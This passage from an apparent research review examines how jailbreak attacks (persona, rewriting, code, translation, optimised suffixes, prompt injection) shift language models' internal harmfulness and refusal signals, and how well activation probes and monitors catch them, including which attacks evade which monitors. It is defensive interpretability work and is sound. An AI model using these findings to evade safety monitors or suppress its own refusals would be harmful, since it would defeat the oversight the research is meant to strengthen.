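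The tension may come partly from how Chua and colleagues built their refusal direction. Both of their directions contrast the same harmful prompts with the same harmless ones, and only the token position differs. They call the second direction "refusal" based on earlier work on that position, and did not compare prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. A rewritten request might therefore score high on this direction because it shares some feature other than refusal with harmful prompts at that token. They also show layer 27 because the two directions are distinct there, but the refusal direction may have little effect on the model's behaviour at that layer.

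Alternatively, the signal could be real but not enough to make the model refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that refusal has several directions, and PAIR might weaken one that Chua and colleagues did not measure. Researchers could test this directly by strengthening the measured direction on PAIR prompts and seeing whether the model starts to refuse. The result only weakly supports using a refusal probe against rewriting attacks until someone replicates it with a direction built from actual refusals.

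### An invented example with four prompts

The invented scores below show what these patterns would mean for a monitor. Their signs and rough sizes follow the Llama-3.1-8B results. Each prompt has a harmfulness score $h$ and a refusal score $r$, and a monitor raises an alarm at 0.5 or above. The combined direction weights both signals equally and has unit length, so its score is $(h+r)/\sqrt{2}$. The either-one rule raises an alarm if $h$ or $r$ reaches 0.5.

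| Prompt | $(h, r)$ | Harmfulness probe | Refusal probe | Combined direction | Either-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (1, 1) | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm (1.41) | Alarm |
| Persona | (0.9, 0.1) | Alarm | Missed | Alarm (0.71) | Alarm |
| Rewriting | (−0.2, 0.8) | Missed | Alarm | Missed (0.42) | Alarm |
| Code | (0.1, 0.1) | Missed | Missed | Missed (0.14) | Missed |

Of these four monitors, only the either-one rule catches everything except the code attack. The combined direction misses the rewriting attack because the attack's negative harmfulness score cancels part of its refusal score. Lowering the combined direction's threshold to 0.42 would catch the attack but also flag a harmless prompt at (0.3, 0.3), which gets the same combined score. The either-one rule lets that prompt through because neither score is high by itself.

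A different single direction, with weights of 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.8 on refusal, would catch both attacks, scoring the persona attack 0.62 and the rewriting attack 0.52. But choosing those weights requires knowing how the attacks will shift the two signals. If a stronger rewriting attack moved the prompt to (−0.6, 0.8), its score would fall to 0.28, while the either-one rule would still catch it.

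The either-one rule can raise the false-alarm rate. If each probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, the rule flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how often both probes flag the same prompts. Keeping the total at 1% generally means raising both thresholds, which could cause the probes to miss some attacks. The rule also depends on rewriting producing refusal scores as high as those Chua and colleagues measured.

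No rule that uses only these two numbers can separate the code attack from a harmless prompt at (0.1, 0.1). Detecting the attack requires another signal, such as the partial recognition of harm that Chua and colleagues found in the model as it wrote its answer.

### Harm and refusal across languages

Translation is a broader test of whether harm can be detected when the model does not refuse. It changes every word of a request while keeping its goal, and models often answer requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English.

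Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most data, but only 43.9% in the six with the least. The refusal rate fell much more for Qwen, from 85.6% to 28.8%, than for Gemma, from 94.5% to 70.3%.

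A single direction computed from the ten high-resource languages separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several in which the models refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. So the information a monitor needs was often present where the models failed to refuse.

It is less certain whether that information represents harmfulness or refusal. Aziz and colleagues call their vector a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. They also chose the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. The same AUROC could come from a tendency to refuse that is too weak to produce a refusal. Adding more of the direction restored refusal in many cases, which also fits this explanation.

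The scores of harmful prompts also shifted downward in low-resource languages. A threshold set on high-resource data could miss many of these prompts, even though the scores still generally ranked them above harmless ones. A few examples from the new language often corrected this, and Llama needed them most. Aziz and colleagues built a system that steers the model towards refusal when a classifier reading ten directions detects harm. They measured success by the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Without examples from the target language, the system reduced Llama's average gap from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, the gap rose to 41.5 points.

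Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separate the two signals more cleanly. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, in six languages. They derived the harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by contrasting the model's refusals with its compliant answers.

At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for different Indian languages averaged 0.95. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. Adding the harmfulness direction at each step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had been answering, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same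 size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

Sarvam-30B could therefore represent harm in much the same way across languages and still fail to refuse in some of them. The signal was stronger in English, though. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts were about one and a half times as far apart in English as in the Indian languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also complied with more harmful prompts in the Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%), but the repeat mainly concerned the components that produce refusal.

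There are exceptions among languages with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with English and Yoruba for comparison:

| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Separation of harmful and harmless activations |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
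| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The last column gives silhouette scores, which compare each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near zero means the groups largely overlap. Refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik also pointed away from the English one and had little effect. Removing the English direction made the model answer nearly all harmful English prompts, but when the Bashkir direction was removed, it answered only 6%.

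Ivanova's results do not directly contradict those of Aziz and colleagues, who found a usable signal even in Yoruba. Two groups can overlap in overall distance and still differ consistently along one direction. But a developer who computed a new direction from Bashkir prompts might get a poor one. Even when Ivanova added the English direction, compliance with harmful requests fell only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Belarusian, it fell from 24% to 1%.

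Some failures happen because the model does not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could recover the goal of a harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of goals in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Larger or otherwise stronger groups of models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%. In the smaller models, many answers that graders labelled harmless were failed attempts, not refusals. A low harmfulness score on such a prompt may therefore mean that the model misunderstood it, not that an attack suppressed the signal. In that case, a monitor built on a more capable model might do better without any change to the probe.

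### How far the separation holds across model families

The separation between harmfulness and refusal also varies between models. Chua and colleagues compared five model families and found the clearest prompt-side separation in Llama and Gemma, while the two directions were more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. If the directions overlap heavily, an attack that lowers one projection tends to lower the other, so a second probe adds less information.

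Even within one model, whether harmfulness and refusal appear separate can depend on the token position where they are measured. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At the instruction token, the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. It had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later position. But when both directions came from the instruction token, their standardised cosine was 0.977, because the prompts used to build them overlapped. A finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate therefore means little unless it specifies the token positions and prompt contrasts used to compute the directions.

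Reblitz-Richardson also asked what information refusal depends on. He swapped only the parts of the activations that represent moral content between matched requests, and measured how much of the effect of a full swap this reproduced. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping 16 moral-content directions reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the wider moral content added nothing.

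In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was in between, and 19 pairs of requests were too few to settle it. If refusal in Llama depends on more than harm, a prompt could weaken refusal by changing the moral framing of a request while the harmfulness score stayed high. That would fit the DAN measurements in the same model, although Reblitz-Richardson tested matched requests, not jailbreaks.

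His attempts to repeat the reply inversion test gave mixed results. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in a first test on Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter repeat on Llama included a random direction of matched size as a control. In that test, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues' causal evidence that the direction tracks harm therefore has independent support in a Qwen model, but not in the Llama model where Chua and colleagues found their clearest differences between attacks.

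## Evidence that different attacks share part of their mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released as a preprint in 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery make the strongest case that jailbreaks have something in common inside the model. They measured how each type of jailbreak changes a model's activations, and found that reversing the change from one type usually stopped the other types too. If attacks share a mechanism, a monitor that detects the shared part would be more likely to catch attacks its developers have never seen.

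### Building a jailbreak vector

A jailbreak vector is the average change that one type of jailbreak makes to a model's activations. To compute it, Ball and colleagues paired each harmful request with a jailbroken version of itself. One pair consisted of a question about tools for cutting down a stop sign, and an instruction to write a Wikipedia article on that question. They subtracted the plain request's activation at the last instruction token from the jailbroken one's, and averaged over 282 pairs:

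$$v_j^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\left[x^{(l)}(J_j(t)) - x^{(l)}(t)\right]$$

Here $t$ is a harmful request, $J_j(t)$ is the same request with jailbreak $j$ applied, and $l$ is a layer near the middle of the model. Both prompts in a pair contain the same harmful request, so the vector should reflect what the jailbreak changes rather than the topic.

The data covered 26 jailbreak types and 352 harmful prompts. Some jailbreaks gave the model a persona, while others forbade it to apologise, hid the request among harmless tasks, or added optimised suffixes. Four of the seven chat models (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) were susceptible to many of these attacks, while the other three, all Llama models, resisted most of them. A jailbreak's vector is informative only if the jailbreak works, so the main analysis used the 12 to 14 most useful types for each susceptible model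 and two or three for each Llama model.

In the four susceptible models, all the jailbreak vectors had positive cosine similarities with one another, and the means were between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors were less similar to them. One came from translating harmful requests into Italian, which was mostly ineffective as a jailbreak, and the other came from contrasting happy and sad statements. The difference in similarity was smaller in MPT 7B.

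These controls don't rule out that some of the similarity comes from the format alone, since most of the jailbreaks surround the request with extra instructions and a translation does not. The dataset contains better controls. One reverses the rules of an attack that forbids apologies, so that the model may apologise freely. It keeps the attack's format but succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests in all four models. If its vector were just as similar to the others, the similarity would be weak evidence about why jailbreaks work.

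### Using one attack's vector against another

Steering provides stronger evidence than similarity. For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful examples that they had not used to build that type's vector, so the attack success rate before steering was 100%. They then scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted each one in turn from the activations at every token.

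In the four susceptible models, every jailbreak vector reduced the average attack success rate below 14%, and most reduced it below 5%. Random vectors of the same length left 57% to 71% of attacks successful. The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every attack example in the three models where the researchers used it, although those suffixes look like gibberish and most of the other attacks are readable text. In the Llama models, jailbreak vectors left at most 18% of attacks successful, compared with 57% to 85% for random vectors, but these tests used only 37 to 50 examples per model.

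Conversely, adding the vectors to the activations for 70 harmful requests produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the vector. Adding a random vector did so at most 19% of the time.

Transfer between attacks was uneven, though. In MPT 7B, 55% of attacks that impose strict style rules still succeeded after steering with the vector from a Wikipedia-article jailbreak. Steering also damaged the models. Qwen, where jailbreak vectors stopped nearly every attack, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the other models lost at most 5. Most steered answers were direct refusals, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole drop in successful attacks.

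### Removing harmfulness from the vectors

Ball and colleagues then tested one possible shared mechanism, that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. They had ChatGPT make each harmful question harmless with as few changes as possible, and used the mean difference in activations between the two sets as a harmfulness vector $h$. In every susceptible model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from $h$. Successful jailbreaks also tended to lower the cosine similarity between $h$ and the activations at the end of the instruction, though much less in MPT 7B.

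To find out how much this matters, they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector $v$:

$$r = v - \frac{v^{\top}h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h.$$

For example, if $v=(-3,4)$ and $h=(1,0)$, the remaining vector $r$ is $(0,4)$. They then repeated the steering test with $r$, which should work about as badly as a random vector if attacks shared only the suppression of harmfulness, and about as well as $v$ if harmfulness played no part.

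| Model | Success after subtracting a random vector | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting the same vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

The table omits Llama 3 8B because the paper gives conflicting figures for it. In most of the other models, removing harmfulness eliminated much but not all of the vectors' effect, though in MPT 7B it made almost no difference. Suppressing harmfulness therefore seems to be an important but partial shared cause of jailbreak success.

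The jailbreak vectors also stayed nearly as similar to one another after the removal. This is less surprising than it sounds. If two jailbreak vectors have cosine similarities $c_1$ and $c_2$ with $h$, then

$$\cos(v_1,v_2) = c_1c_2 + \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}\,\cos(r_1,r_2).$$

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both −0.4 and the two vectors have a similarity of 0.6, the harmfulness component contributes only 0.16 of that similarity. After this component is removed from both vectors, their similarity is still 0.52. The harmfulness component could nevertheless account for much of the vectors' effect on the model.

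The results also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. When the vectors were tested without their harmfulness components in Vicuna 13B, the one from an attack that imposes style rules still worked well, leaving only 10% of attacks successful. The one from an attack that uses examples in a data format left 71% successful, slightly more than a random vector. Harmfulness suppression thus accounts for nearly all of the effect of some vectors but much less for others.

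The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not track attack success. Hiding a request among poetry tasks produced one of the largest drops, but worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a prompt casting the model as an "evil confidant" produced a fairly small drop and worked on 96% of requests. This comparison is between jailbreak types and measures the drop only on successful examples, so it cannot show whether a larger drop makes a particular prompt more likely to succeed.

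The removal test also depends on how well $h$ captures harmfulness. Ball and colleagues checked $h$ by adding it to the activations for harmless questions, which made the models refuse. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding either a harmfulness or a refusal direction has this effect, so the refusals don't show which of the two $h$ represents. Some of the "harmfulness" in the jailbreak vectors may be refusal. In the example from MPT 7B, the model declined to take a side on social causes but then answered anyway. If $h$ was a poor measure of harm in that model, removing it would have left most of the relevant signal in place. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction may miss part of how a model represents harm.

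### A shared remedy without a shared route

Ball and colleagues found that one attack's vector also works against other attacks, and they conclude that the attacks share an underlying mechanism. However, the vector may act later in the computation than the point where the attacks differ.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 3, and two components normally contribute 2 each. Attack A switches off the first component and attack B switches off the second. Either attack leaves the signal at 2, so the model answers. The jailbreak vector for attack A includes a change of −2 in the refusal signal. Subtracting that vector brings the signal back to 4 under either attack, so the model refuses even though the attacks switch off different components.

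A remedy can be even less specific than this. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, replacing the activation at the start of the attacked answer with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, and so did an average from harmless prompts. The repair therefore worked by disrupting the attack rather than by restoring information about harm. Ball and colleagues' tests with random vectors make it unlikely that simple disruption explains their results, but a general push towards refusal still could.

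Chowdhury and colleagues found evidence that the scenario and the closing instructions of one roleplay attack act through separate routes in Llama-3.1-8B. Undoing the scenario's effect on three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. For the closing instructions, the most effective single site was the MLP in layer 10, where undoing their effect cut compliance by 33 points. However, shifting the activations just before the answer countered both parts of the prompt. The shift that countered the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B, so its effect was not specific to harmful requests.

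MMLU would not reveal this kind of side effect, because models have little reason to refuse exam questions. A better test would subtract Ball and colleagues' vectors while the model responds to harmless requests that sound dangerous. A large rise in refusals would suggest that subtracting the vectors mainly makes the model more likely to refuse in general.

If the attacks share a drop in harmfulness, a harmfulness probe will detect them poorly, because every attack lowers its score. A probe could instead measure activations along one attack's jailbreak vector. If two attacks' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.55, the second attack moves activations along the first one's direction by an average of 55% of the length of the second attack's vector. That might be enough to detect the second attack, but harmless prompts in the same format could move activations the same way. Ball and colleagues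 tested steering, not detection, and Kirch and colleagues' probes for predicting attack success often failed on attack methods that were not in their training data.

### Why persona attacks give different results

Ball and colleagues measured a drop in the harmfulness signal for all the jailbreaks they analysed in Vicuna 13B, including two persona attacks. The finding that effective jailbreaks lower this signal seems to conflict with that of Chua and colleagues, whose persona attack left it intact in Llama-3.1-8B.

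Both teams read the last instruction token, which belongs to the jailbreak if the jailbreak adds text after the request. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a token's distance from the request can affect the reading. When roleplay overcame refusal in three models, the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the original direction kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request's own tokens, but only 9–14% at the template tokens just before the answer. Where the model still refused, the difference kept 26–30% of its strength at the template tokens.

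Ball and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends on the whole activation, while Chua and colleagues' persona result comes from projections. If an attack moves an activation from $(3,0)$ to $(3,4)$, its cosine similarity with the direction $(1,0)$ falls from 1 to 0.6, but its projection onto that direction stays at 3. So a drop in cosine similarity does not by itself mean that a probe would miss the attack.

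The choice of layer could also contribute to the difference. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12. A harmfulness vector from such a layer could reflect a loss of refusal. But Chua and colleagues found that their persona attack had a high harmfulness projection from layer 12 onwards, so the layer alone does not explain the difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

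The remaining possible explanations are differences between the models and between the attacks. Ball and colleagues left the two persona attacks out of their harmfulness analysis of the Llama models because the attacks worked on at most 10% of requests there, so there is no direct comparison with Chua and colleagues' result in a similar model. The small drop for the "evil confidant" in Qwen suggests that persona attacks differ from one another or between models. Measuring both cosine similarity and projection for the same persona prompts in Vicuna and Llama-3.1-8B would show which explanation matters most.

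### Shared and separate pathways

In 2024, He and colleagues looked for common mechanisms in individual components. In each of five models, they identified the attention head that most favoured words of refusal and the one that most favoured words of agreement. They then measured how seven attacks changed these heads' contributions. Some of the results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
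|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (altered jailbreak templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (evolved readable prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He and colleagues describe a common pattern in which jailbreaks strengthen agreement and weaken refusal. In this model, three of the seven attacks clearly did both: DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. The last two, which are not in the table, present the request as a task such as filling in a table or completing code. GCG and PAIR strengthened agreement without weakening the refusal head, while GPTFuzz mainly weakened refusal. AutoDAN changed both heads relatively little. In one AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing and then answered.

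The pattern also varied between models. CodeChameleon cut the refusal head's contribution to 0.48 in Llama-2-7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B. Two heads are only part of each model's refusal mechanism, so these figures do not measure the strength of the total refusal signal.

He and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones and applied them to the jailbreaks. When a jailbreak scored as safer on the probes, the two heads had generally shifted further towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Different combinations of changes in the heads could therefore lead to similar changes in the activations.

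He et al. also suggest that the attacks share a core mechanism because the probes classified most of them as safe in about the first ten layers. This is weaker evidence, since in Llama-2-7B the probes became highly accurate only around the tenth layer. In that model's later layers, the probes still classified DeepInception and CodeChameleon as safe but classified PAIR and AutoDAN as harmful.

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study of Llama-3-8B that found both a shared pathway and a separate one. When a security researcher used the paper's software to switch off neurons that help the model resist AutoDAN, resistance to human-written jailbreaks and GPT-Fuzzer fell much more than resistance to TAP, an attack that rewrites the request. AutoDAN, GPT-Fuzzer and the human-written jailbreaks all place a template before the request, and the model's activations changed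 in similar ways from layer to layer under all three, but followed a different pattern under TAP.

Before the intervention, the model resisted even AutoDAN, the most successful of the five attacks tested, about two-thirds of the time, so TAP's smaller drop was not due to the model having little resistance to lose. But the finding rests on one expert's exploration of one model, and identifying a set of neurons that helps resist several attacks does not show how those attacks work.

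The same researcher also found a defence that worked across these pathways. Some neurons reduced harmfulness when the model resisted an attack but increased it when the attack succeeded. Fine-tuning the model with extra weight on these neurons, and on earlier ones linked to them, improved its resistance to all five attacks, including TAP. The training data contained examples of every attack, so this does not show that the defence would work against a new one. The model also refused substantially more harmless requests after the fine-tuning.

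## How well probes detect attacks they were not trained on

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so a deployed probe will encounter attacks that its developers never saw. Researchers estimate how well it will detect them by leaving one family of attacks out of the training data and then testing the probe on that family. The test also provides evidence about whether jailbreaks share a mechanism, because a probe that has learned something common to all jailbreaks should also detect an unfamiliar one. However, a probe can fail for reasons unrelated to how the attacks work.

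### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch and colleagues ran this test on five open models in the 2025 version of their study. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also tried each request in its original wording, for a total of 10,800 attempts. The median attack succeeded on 2% of requests in Llama 3.2 3B, 4% in both Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 10% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 26% in Ministral 8B, which lacks explicit safety fine-tuning.

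The probes read the activation at the prompt's last token and predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed. The linear probe was a logistic regression, so it used a single direction. The other two, an MLP with a hidden layer of eight units and a two-layer transformer, could combine features in more complex ways. For known attacks, the researchers trained and tested the probes on data that was half successes and half failures. They then took the most successful attacks and left one at a time out of training. The table gives the range across the three types of probe for known attacks and the mean across attacks for held-out ones.

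| Model | Accuracy on known attacks | Held-out attacks, linear | Held-out attacks, MLP | Held-out attacks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Mean accuracy on held-out attacks was at most 64% in every model except Ministral, and some probes for Gemma and Qwen averaged below the 50% expected from guessing. The means hide large differences between attacks. The paper plots the individual accuracies as bars without printing their values, but it does give the share of held-out attacks on which each probe exceeded 80%. In Ministral this was 5 of 11 attacks for every type of probe, and in the other models it ranged from none to 4. (The text describes ten held-out attacks, but the chart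 shows eleven.)

More flexible probes did about as poorly as linear ones. Averaged over the five models, held-out accuracy was 59% for linear probes, 57% for MLPs and 61% for transformers. The restriction to a single direction was therefore not the main reason the probes transferred poorly.

Shifting activations in one direction along the features that the MLP probes had learned raised the models' average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, and shifting them in the opposite direction cut it to 5%. This is evidence that those features causally affect compliance.

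Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct, non-linear features, and that this challenges earlier work suggesting universal ones. They call a feature universal only if it is simple enough for current probes to find, so their results do not rule out a shared feature that these probes missed.

### Other explanations for the poor transfer

A shortage of training data is one possible cause of the poor transfer. Half of each dataset consists of successful jailbreaks, which limits its size because most of these models resisted most attacks. The sizes of the test sets for known attacks imply about 4,600 training examples for Ministral, 2,000 for Qwen, and 800 to 1,200 for each of the other models. The probes in the held-out test probably had fewer. Each activation has 3,072 to 4,096 coordinates, so Ministral was the only model with more training examples than coordinates.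 It was also the only one with good transfer. But Qwen had the second-largest training set and the worst transfer, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

Differences in success rates between attacks could also distort the results. All but one of the held-out test sets contained 300 prompts, the same as the number of requests, which suggests the researchers tested on every attempt and did not balance successes and failures. On Llama 3.2, the best attack worked on only 14% of requests, so a rule that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on any attack. The probes averaged 55–64% accuracy, which means they predicted success far too often.

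A probe can make this mistake even if it ranks the prompts perfectly. Suppose 30 of 300 attempts succeed and the probe gives those 30 the highest scores. If 150 attempts score above its threshold for predicting success, it will be wrong about 120 of them and its accuracy will be 60%. If all 300 do, its accuracy will be 10%, well below chance. The attack may work exactly like those in the training data but raise all the scores. Predicting success too often would reduce accuracy less in Ministral, where the best attack works more than 90% of the time.

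Probes also lose accuracy on new attacks when the test sets are balanced. In an earlier version of the study, a 2024 workshop paper on Gemma, Kirch and colleagues held out nine attacks and gave each test set equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy fell from 93% on known attacks to 64% on held-out ones for linear probes, and from 87% to 59% for MLPs. The test sets had only 62 to 202 prompts each. With 62 prompts, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so an accuracy slightly below 50% on one attack could be chance.

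The workshop paper also raises the possibility that the probes learned to recognise the type of attack rather than whether it succeeded. In that version of the data, a prompt with five examples of compliance succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma, while optimised suffixes succeeded 10% of the time. A probe could do well on known attacks just by telling these two apart, and the activations did cluster by attack method. Telling them apart would not help with an attack the probe was not trained on.

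Calculating AUROC separately for each held-out attack would help to distinguish these explanations, because neither the attack's success rate nor a uniform shift in the scores affects it. A high AUROC with low accuracy would point to a misplaced threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe had learned nothing useful about whether the new attack succeeds. An AUROC well below 0.5 would mean that the features associated with success in the training attacks were associated with failure in the new one, which would be much better evidence that the attacks differ.

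A low AUROC on unseen attacks could result from differences in how the jailbreaks work internally or from too little training data. Researchers could test for a lack of data by adding training examples and attack methods in stages. If AUROC on unseen attacks kept rising, the original probes probably had too little data to find a common feature.

Even a valid finding about jailbreak success would not directly apply to monitors of harmful intent, because they should flag failed attempts too.

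### Measuring success and harm separately

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same prompts in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals and wrote each one in a plain form and inside a jailbreak wrapper from one of five families. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which Kirch and colleagues also studied. Their score combines measurements of where the model's attention heads attend, so it is not a single-direction probe, but it requires the same choice between labels.

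A score trained on harmfulness separated wrapped harmful prompts from wrapped harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.803, down from 0.936 without the wrappers. But among the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, giving an AUROC for success of 0.220, far below chance. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the score blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. A harmfulness monitor can therefore look effective on a collection of attacks while missing most of the ones that succeed. Successful attacks also tended to score lower than failed ones in other target models and when a second judge assessed the answers.

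When Luo and colleagues trained on attack success instead, the same attention measurements predicted it well. The AUROC was 0.930 when the training data included every wrapper family and 0.875 on families left out. Recognising the wrapper does not fully explain the 0.930, because a baseline based on each family's success rate scored 0.156 lower.

Luo and colleagues found good transfer in a model where Kirch and colleagues' probes averaged only 55–62% accuracy. The two results are hard to compare because Luo and colleagues reported AUROC rather than accuracy, and the probes read different signals. The attacks also differed. Luo and colleagues' five wrapper families were all templates placed around the same goals, whereas Kirch and colleagues' attacks included ciphers, optimised suffixes and many-shot prompts. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their result extends across such different techniques.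 Three of their families produced only two successes each, so 21 of the 27 successes came from the other two.

### Good ranking with few detections

A stricter version of the held-out test is to train a harmfulness probe without any jailbreaks and then test it on them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts that included none of the twelve attack families in their test. They then set thresholds using prompts from real users.

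| Model | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

These AUROCs suggest that much of what the probe learned from ordinary harmful requests carried over to jailbreaks. But at a 1% false positive rate, the probe missed more than half of the attacks in every model, even though the attackers had not tried to evade it.

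Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, and the probe shows both on SAA, an attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix. In Llama 3, the probe's AUROC on SAA was 0.586, so it could barely tell the attack from harmless prompts and no threshold would have worked well. In Llama 2 and Vicuna, the AUROC was about 0.88, but the probe caught almost none of the SAA prompts at a 5% false positive rate because they scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%.

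In the second case, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples at every layer. In Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

The choice of harmless prompts for setting the threshold can also make transfer look better than it is. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, the linear probe for Llama 3 caught 88.0% of attacks instead of 68.3%. But that threshold flagged 12.4% of real users' harmless prompts rather than the intended 5%.

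### How unfamiliar the test data is

Some researchers hold out whole datasets instead of attack families. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, AUROCs were 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on the held-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The gap in accuracy for individual datasets ranged from 1 to 25 points. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar test with 29 datasets on Llama-3.1-8B. The best type of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The 0.918 average covers only the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, since AUROC requires both.

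A new dataset may use a familiar attack technique but differ from the training data in topic, length or formatting, so a drop in performance could mean that the probe had learned surface cues. The dataset may also differ in only one respect. For example, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests its FrameShield detector on harmful goals that were absent from calibration, which provides little evidence about how well it detects new techniques.

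Probes can detect new attacks very well when those attacks closely resemble the ones they were trained on. *BASIS* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Its six types of injection all insert an instruction into otherwise ordinary data and differ mainly in the words that introduce it. Probes for Qwen3-8B trained on one type separated the other five from clean inputs with a perfect AUROC. Training on all six improved only the calibration of the probes' confidence.

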